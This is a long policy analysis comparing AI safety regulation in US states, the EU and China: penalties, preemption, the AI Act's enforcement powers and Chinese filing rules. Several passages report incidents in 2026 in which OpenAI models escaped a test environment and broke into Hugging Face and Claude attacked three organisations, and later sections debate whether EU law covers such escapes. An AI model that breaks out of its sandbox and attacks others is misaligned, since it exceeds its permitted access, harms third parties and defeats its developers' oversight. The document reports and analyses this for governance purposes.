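| Filing required before operating | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

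The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. A Chinese company with a large enough model and enough revenue would therefore come under the act if it sold there. The act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services. Developers fund this office, and it can add reporting duties without new legislation.

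New York's filing rule resembles a licence in that no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement contains little more than names, addresses and owners, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. OpenAI could ignore the rule for a year for $365,000 plus its unpaid fees, unless the attorney general persuaded a court to order it to stop under New York's older law against repeated illegal acts in business.

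Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent firm to check whether it has followed the framework rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. A late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish a redacted report within 30 days. An auditor could catch a company that breaks its promises, but has no duty to assess whether those promises were adequate.

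*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also included outside evaluation duties. These were later dropped from both bills, in New York after fierce opposition. The paper finds that states have generally passed bills that resemble what the companies already do, while stricter ones have failed.

The best-known failure is SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), it also contained mandatory audits, a regulatory board and bans on deploying some models. SB 1047 would have given California something closer to Washington's power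 over releases, whereas SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release.

### Older laws that may reach further

State attorneys general also have powers that predate AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can count violations by the number of customers affected, so the total can be very large. The court can also order the company to change its conduct. Attorney General Rob Bonta has issued two advisories reminding companies that existing law applies to AI, and he opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexual images made with xAI's Grok, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

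Public nuisance, an even older idea, lets the state act against conduct that harms a whole community, even when no statute forbids the conduct. Californian counties and cities used it against lead paint makers, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But that case had taken 19 years, and Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar theory against an opioid maker in 2021. California relied on public nuisance and the unfair-practices law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times.

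American states have so far extracted the most from AI developers through their power to supervise charities. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. A state attorney general can sue them if they don't. When OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company that could raise money easily, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

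Bonta's office investigated for about a year and a half. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), it announced in October 2025 that it would allow the plan. It had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI also promised to give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

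These conditions go further than SB 53 because they give a committee of OpenAI's parent the power to stop a release. However, the parent's board overlaps heavily with OpenAI's. The method is also hard to repeat, because Anthropic, Google and Meta did not begin as charities, and the states had the most leverage over OpenAI while it was waiting for their consent.

### The first tests of SB 53

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, "OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases", *Fortune*, 2026). In May OpenAI had published the framework that the act requires, in which it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released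 a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said it had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and that the separate framework it wrote for SB 53 explains how those practices fit the legal requirements. This answer is weakest on loss of control, because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. SB 53 also requires the report on each new model to summarise the assessments that the company made under its published framework. On the facts as Fortune gives them, OpenAI has a case to answer. But only Bonta can sue, and a court could still accept the assessments made under the Preparedness Framework as equivalent.

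Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

The other test was the July hack, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because of the act's definitions, which count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack by an unsupervised model only if it does damage on a catastrophic scale. So a developer might have no duty under the act to tell anyone if its frontier model broke out and attacked another company. Wiener said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

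### Whether such small penalties matter

OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 comes to about $1 million every 15 minutes. If a court fined the company the maximum for all three violations that the Midas Project alleges, the fines would total less than an hour's revenue.

Critics also doubt that officials would find out about most violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's analysis objects that the act requires companies to disclose their intentions rather than demonstrate that their models are safe.

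One reply is that a company may face more than the fine. The act's duties are additional to those under other laws, and the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices unlawful under another statute. So Bonta could probably ask a court to order a company to follow its framework, and the company would be in contempt if it ignored the order. No court has yet decided this.

Disclosure also creates evidence, and the Midas Project could make its accusation because SB 53 had forced OpenAI to write down what it would do. This approach also has support beyond the usual advocates of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

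Still, $1 million would hardly deter a company with a valuable model ready for release. The act is much more likely to change what developers document and disclose than what they build.

### Interstate commerce and free speech

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this a rule, called the dormant commerce clause, that a state may not discriminate against or unduly burden that trade, even when Congress has passed no law. xAI used the rule in April 2026 to challenge a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law would apply to any system that affected a single Colorado resident, wherever its developer was based. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) sets out the complaint.

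The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) supports the states. The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pigs were raised outside the state. It refused to strike down a state law merely because the law changed how companies behaved elsewhere. California has an even stronger case for regulating AI because most frontier developers are based there, while Illinois would have to rely on the developers having customers in the state.

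But a farmer can raise some pigs differently for California, while a developer usually trains one model for everybody. If states made conflicting demands about training, they would burden trade much more than they do by requiring similar documents in three places. For now the demands hardly conflict. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in February that the RAISE Act was the opposite of a patchwork because it harmonises with SB 53.

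Free speech may be the harder problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a Californian law that required social networks to report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech, because it compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument against a compulsory safety framework. California would reply that SB 53 requires factual information about a product, as a label does, and courts allow states more freedom to require such disclosures. No court has ruled on a constitutional challenge to any of the three frontier laws.

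### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money.

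Pam Bondi, then attorney general, set up the task force on 9 January 2026. In her memo, she complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is illegal for some other reason, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. But it can't cancel state laws itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts it with airline deregulation, where Congress expressly barred states from regulating fares and routes. Without such a statute, the task force has to persuade judges case by case.

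The federal effort against state AI laws has achieved little so far. On 24 April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer (*Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026). The department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the task force was behind the intervention (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The intervention could encourage challenges to other state AI laws, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the law.

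The administration can count this as a success, although Colorado's legislators had been trying to revise the law before anyone sued. The case is a poor guide to what will happen to SB 53. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law compelled and authorised discrimination by race and sex, and that argument does not apply to a rule about reporting cyberattacks. No federal lawsuit against the California, New York or Illinois frontier law is publicly known.

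In the clearest court result of 2026, a state won against a private company. xAI sued Minnesota in July over the state's ban on tools that turn photographs of people into fake nudes. A federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI has appealed. The case concerned free speech and urgency, so other states can learn little from it about preemption.

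In July the Federal Trade Commission tried a different route, proposing a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Courts sometimes find that federal rules override state rules by implication, but SB 53 has no federal statute on frontier safety to conflict with.

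Congress remains the main threat to the state laws. One bipartisan House draft would have barred states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three frontier laws.

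In November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. The federal act would override weaker state laws but not those that protected people more. Somebody would have to decide whether, for example, a 72-hour deadline with small fines is more protective than a longer one with large fines. Trump could also veto a bill that left the strictest state laws in place.

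## The view that the EU can bind foreign developers through its market

Europe has many of the frontier developers' customers but very few of their staff, chips and shareholders. People who think the EU can bind these companies anyway argue that any company that wants to keep selling to Europeans has to follow European rules, wherever it is based. A stronger version of the argument is that companies will follow those rules everywhere, because making one product for the whole world costs less than making a separate one for Europe.

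Apple's switch to USB-C is a familiar example. In 2022 the EU passed a law requiring new phones to have a USB-C port by the end of 2024. Apple had argued against the rule, but from 2023 it put the port on new iPhones worldwide, including those sold in the United States, where Congress had never voted on such a requirement.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded the theory in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. Sometimes companies apply EU rules worldwide because it suits them (the *de facto* effect). Sometimes other governments copy the rules (the *de jure* effect), often encouraged by companies that already comply and want their rivals to bear the same costs. Bradford thinks that companies will apply EU rules worldwide only under five conditions:

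- the market is too large for companies to abandon
- the government has the capacity to write rules and enforce them
- it chooses to make those rules strict, since a company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the rest
- the rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, unlike capital
- companies can't cheaply make different versions for different markets

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, applied the theory to AI in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft AI Act then dealt mostly with "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the draft to have a *de facto* effect, especially on large American companies selling high-risk systems. Much would depend on how early in development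 a company had to make separate versions of its product. A company would probably build one compliant model for everybody if the EU set requirements for training, but it could show a required on-screen notice only to Europeans.

Nobody has been able to test the main prediction, because legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest. But asking when a company has to offer different versions of its product in different markets is useful for thinking about frontier models.

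### How well frontier AI fits the conditions

The EU is probably the most valuable foreign market for American developers, but Anthropic's mostly American sales suggest that they could survive without it. Chinese developers would lose less, since many of their European users download the models for free.

The EU has less regulatory capacity than its reputation suggests. According to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The office can also call on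 a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission has decades of experience with competition cases against technology companies, but that experience is little preparation for assessing whether a model can break into a power station's systems.

The EU's rules are strict. Its duties are binding, its fines can be about a thousand times larger than California's, and its officials can test models themselves. However, most of the leading developers had already promised to do similar things, so the rules may change their conduct less than one would expect.

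Rules based on where customers live are also hard to avoid, since few Europeans would emigrate to escape the AI Act and a developer cannot escape it by moving its head office. A developer can still keep a product out of Europe, at least for a while, and some have done so.

The last condition is the most doubtful. Training a frontier model costs so much that no developer would train a separate one for Europe. If the EU requires better protection against the theft of model weights, the whole world benefits, because a company can't secure one set of weights only for its European customers. The same is largely true of safety testing. But once a model exists, dividing the market is easy. Companies already decide country by country whether and when to offer a service, and with which filters. So EU law may affect how developers test and protect their models worldwide, but have much less effect on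 what they let people outside Europe do with them.

The record of governments copying the EU is mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, takes a similar risk-based approach. Colorado's 2024 law borrowed the EU's idea of high-risk systems, but the state has since replaced that law with a weaker one. California's SB 53 has a lot in common with the EU's rules for the most advanced models, but it is hard to say who influenced whom, because their drafters worked at about the same time and drew on the companies' own safety frameworks.

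### How the AI Act reaches a company abroad

The AI Act covers a foreign company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this "placing on the market". The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives examples, including supplying the model through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service, or an app that contains it. DeepSeek told Italian officials that European law did not apply to it, but it would have trouble making that argument under the AI Act while Europeans can download its models.

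In-house use of a model can also count as placing it on the market. This happens if the developer builds the model into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. An exception covers purely internal processes that don't affect anyone's rights, but it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). However, the act defines putting into service as supply for use *in the Union*. The act may therefore cover an American developer whose engineers use an unreleased model in a Paris office, but a developer that keeps the model in San Francisco has a good argument that it isn't covered.

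Before placing a model on the EU market, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to deal with the AI Office. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers requests, and must resign and tell the AI Office if it believes the developer is breaking the act. The requirement gives officials a contact in the EU, which Italian officials lacked with DeepSeek, but not necessarily any assets to seize.

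As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A great many models meet this test, but the stricter duties apply only to those with systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers that come from the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities. This threshold is a tenth of California's.

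A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model isn't dangerous despite its size, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so arguing doesn't delay them. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. This could matter for Chinese developers that have fewer chips and try to get more out of each one.

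A company that adapts someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third as much computation as training the original model did. Most European firms that fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen will therefore not take over Alibaba's duties.

### What developers have to do

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation about the model, including how it was trained, and give it to the AI Office on request
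- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Free, open-source models whose weights and architecture are public are exempt from the documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. So DeepSeek has the same duties for an open-weight model as OpenAI has for a closed one, once both are powerful enough to have systemic risk.

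Article 55 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must protect the model and the machines it runs on from cyberattack.

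The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's list of reportable incidents.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

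### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is a few sentences long, and a developer could reasonably ask what it means to "assess and mitigate" a systemic risk. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to answer that question. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only developers of models with systemic risk need the last one.

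A company that follows the safety chapter writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and reports on each new model to the AI Office. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, which can include a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights, and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The July hack of Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, but if the act covered the model, a developer would probably have to report a similar attack under the Code within a week.

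Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the list of signatories when the Commission first published it in August 2025.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and its legal effect is limited. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the act, but this does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official EU technical standard would. A company that doesn't sign has to find another way to show compliance and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, and other companies can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The Commission also has to take Code commitments into account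 when it sets a fine.

Unlike in California, breaking a promise made under the Code is not an offence in itself. The EU would have to show that the company had broken the AI Act, and could use the broken promise as evidence. Meta has the same legal duties as Anthropic, so it hasn't escaped much by refusing to sign the Code.

### The Commission's powers, from mildest to most severe

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use formal powers if those fail.

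Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to provide documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August, including some to Chinese companies.

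If the documents aren't enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the European AI Board, on which the national governments are represented. It can demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. This is a much stronger power than anything in the three American state laws. Before August the Commission had to rely on persuasion. It spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

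The same article describes this as a power to demand an evaluation before a model's release in Europe, but the act's text doesn't go that far. A developer has to notify the Commission about a powerful model but doesn't need permission to sell it.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission can ask for next. It can tell a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, or to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The act requires only that such measures be "necessary and appropriate", so the courts would have to decide how dangerous a model must be before the Commission can remove it.

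A recall would be fairly simple for ChatGPT or Claude, which run on computers that the developers control, but it would have almost no effect on an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

A developer in talks with the AI Office over a systemic risk can offer to fix the problem. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter. EU competition officials have settled many cases this way. Settling is faster than litigation, and the company doesn't have to admit that it broke the law. But understaffed officials may accept vague promises.

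The maximum fine for an intentional or negligent breach is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of expected 2026 revenue would be a little over $1 billion. Christoph puts the figure for Google's parent, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

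The European Commission's *Article 101* page places ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model under the same 3% cap as breaches of the main duties. Christoph also mistakenly writes that the cap for these offences falls to 1% of turnover, or €7.5 million. The 1% figure comes from Article 99(5), on misleading information given to national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems, as a chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows. Under a 1% cap, a developer that had broken a serious duty could have saved money by hiding the evidence.

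These powers work more slowly than the US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which took effect at once. If a developer refused to withdraw a model from Europe, the Commission's remedy under this part of the act would be a fine, imposed after a hearing. Article 101 doesn't clearly provide for a daily penalty until the developer complies.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, was seen as a retreat, and it did delay the rules for high-risk systems. Duties for uses such as sorting job applicants were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The package also gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of AI systems already on sale.

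The duties for general-purpose models, the 10^25 threshold, the powers in Articles 91 to 93 and the fines all survived. But the Commission lost the power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU.

For frontier developers the amendments also made enforcement tougher in one respect. The text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office sole charge of most AI *systems* whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is a system in this sense, and GPT-6 is a model. The AI Office also has charge of systems built into the very largest platforms and search engines. Over these systems it can:

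- enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff
- order a company to keep documents
- charge a company that breaks the rules for the cost of investigating it
- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys, which would be almost $5 million a day for OpenAI

The AI Office also has the powers that a 2019 regulation gives national officials over unsafe products. As a last resort against a serious risk, it can have internet companies restrict access to a website. This is the closest the EU can come to shutting down a service run from abroad, although the block would apply only in Europe and some users would get around it.

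The stronger powers cover the rules for systems, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine and the list of banned practices, but not the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. Oddly, officials can impose a daily penalty over a missing label on a chatbot but have no equally clear power over a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Christoph points out that the extra work also falls on an office that was already short of staff.

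### Other EU laws that apply to developers

| Law | What it covers | Maximum fine (share of worldwide turnover) | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model duties | General-purpose models | 3% | Commission |
| AI Act, banned practices | AI systems | 7% | AI Office for developers' own systems, national authorities for most others |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data | 4% | National data protection authorities |
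| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines | 6% | Commission, for the largest services |
| Digital Markets Act | Dominant "gatekeeper" platforms | 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches | Commission |

Data protection law was the first law to stop a frontier developer's product in Europe. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access after publishing more about its use of personal data and giving Europeans a form for objecting to it. At about the same time, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training, though it didn't attribute the setting to Italy's order and may have planned it anyway. But the objection form was only for Europeans, which shows how easily a company can limit a concession to the market that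 demanded it.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok, xAI's chatbot, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Commission was investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its service in the EU.

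The investigation concerned X as a platform, not xAI as a model developer. An identical chatbot with no social network attached would have been much harder to reach under this law in January. The Commission closed part of that gap in August, when it placed ChatGPT's search function under the same duties. In response to the investigation, X tightened some of Grok's image tools for all users but blocked other requests only in countries where the images were illegal. Some of the changes prompted by European law therefore did not apply worldwide, even though the images were widely condemned.

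The Digital Markets Act limits how freely companies the Commission has named as gatekeepers, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, can use one dominant service to promote another. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses. This affects how Google distributes its models but doesn't regulate their safety. The Commission fined Google €890 million under the Act in July 2026, and President Trump responded by threatening tariffs.

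The newest rule is the ban on "nudification" apps, which legislators added to the AI Act through the Omnibus a few months after the Grok images spread. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A company breaks the ban if this is the purpose of its system, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without much technical effort and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

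So a general image generator with poor safeguards can be illegal even if its developer never intended this use. This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring a specific safety level before release, and it carries the act's highest fines, 7% of turnover or €35 million. Providers can still develop models with this capability, as long as the systems they offer have adequate safeguards.

### Whether the act covers models in testing

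Incidents during AI testing in summer 2026 exposed a dispute about when the AI Act begins to apply. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies by December. Both can argue that the act doesn't cover research.

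The EU's AI Act has several exemptions for research and development. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts models made and used solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Legislators wanted companies and universities to be able to experiment without paperwork for every prototype.

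Some lawyers conclude that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site. On this reading, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model and have no duties under the act, though it might still be liable under computer-crime law or to the companies it had harmed. The headline summary of *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that lawyers dispute the act's reach over these hacks.

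A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico reads the act differently. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This reading is appealing because it would be strange for a law about large-scale risks to ignore an AI system that escapes and attacks people. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

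But the official's version fits the text badly. The test in the act is whether a company has supplied a model for distribution or use in the course of business. A model that breaks into another company's servers affects that company, but nobody has supplied the model to it.

The Commission has better arguments. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model goes on the market. Two OpenAI models powered the agent that attacked Hugging Face, according to Soares. If either was already on sale in Europe, testing it further would not bring it back under the exemption. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that stem from "the development" of the model. Even if that duty begins only on release, a developer that released a model in Europe in September would then have to account for a breakout during testing in July. People familiar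 with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could make a similar argument, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Article 2(8) exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test stopped being a laboratory test once the model reached the internet and attacked real computers. The companies would answer that real-world testing means a planned trial, not an accident, which seems the more natural meaning.

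Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts that training a model and experimenting with it fall outside the act. But it argues that the act can apply once a company deploys a system, whether to customers or internally, or once people in the EU use the system's output. This would cover a developer that used its unreleased model to write production code for months, though probably not one whose model escaped from a test. Recital 25 of the act, which explains the exemption, offers some support. It says that AI systems used to carry out research should remain subject to the act unless they were made solely for scientific research, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

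If the lawyers are right, California's SB 53 reaches further than the EU's AI Act on this point, because it also covers models that a large developer uses only in-house. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, but they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

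## The view that China can command its developers

Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, sued the government and kept its terms of use. No Chinese developer is known to have defied Beijing in the same way. People who think China has the most control over its own companies point out that a Chinese developer has few ways to escape it. Its founders, staff and computers are mostly in China, where the courts answer to the same Party as the regulators. Officials can also combine formal penalties with informal pressure, and rarely have to explain themselves.

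### Ant and Alibaba

The usual example, the suspension of Ant Group's stock market listing, predates ChatGPT. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai attacking China's financial regulators for stifling innovation. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong and raise at least $34 billion, which would have been a world record. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. Ant already had its approvals, and investors had placed their orders.

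In December 2020 China's market regulator began investigating Alibaba for making merchants sell only on its platforms. In April 2021, less than four months later, it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. Alibaba accepted the decision and published a letter expressing gratitude. The European Commission fined Google about the same amount for favouring its own shopping service, but took nearly seven years to do so, and Google's appeals lasted another seven.

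Five months after the fine, Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan to "common prosperity", President Xi Jinping's campaign against inequality. Ma largely disappeared from public life for a while and gave up control of Ant in 2023. These cases are good evidence that officials can move fast against a very rich company when the top leaders want them to, but weaker evidence about AI, where the leaders have mostly had other goals.

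### Permission to open a service

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, impose this rule on services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every popular chatbot. Lawyers at the Beijing firm Han Kun trace the public-opinion test to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on synthetic media.

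The company first tests itself against a technical standard. It must sample its training data and drop any source in which more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from incitement to overthrow the state to breaches of trade secrets. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model must refuse at least 95% of the time, and another 500, many of them about Chinese politics and history, that the model may refuse no more than 5% of the time. This last set prevents a company from passing by training its chatbot to avoid every delicate subject.

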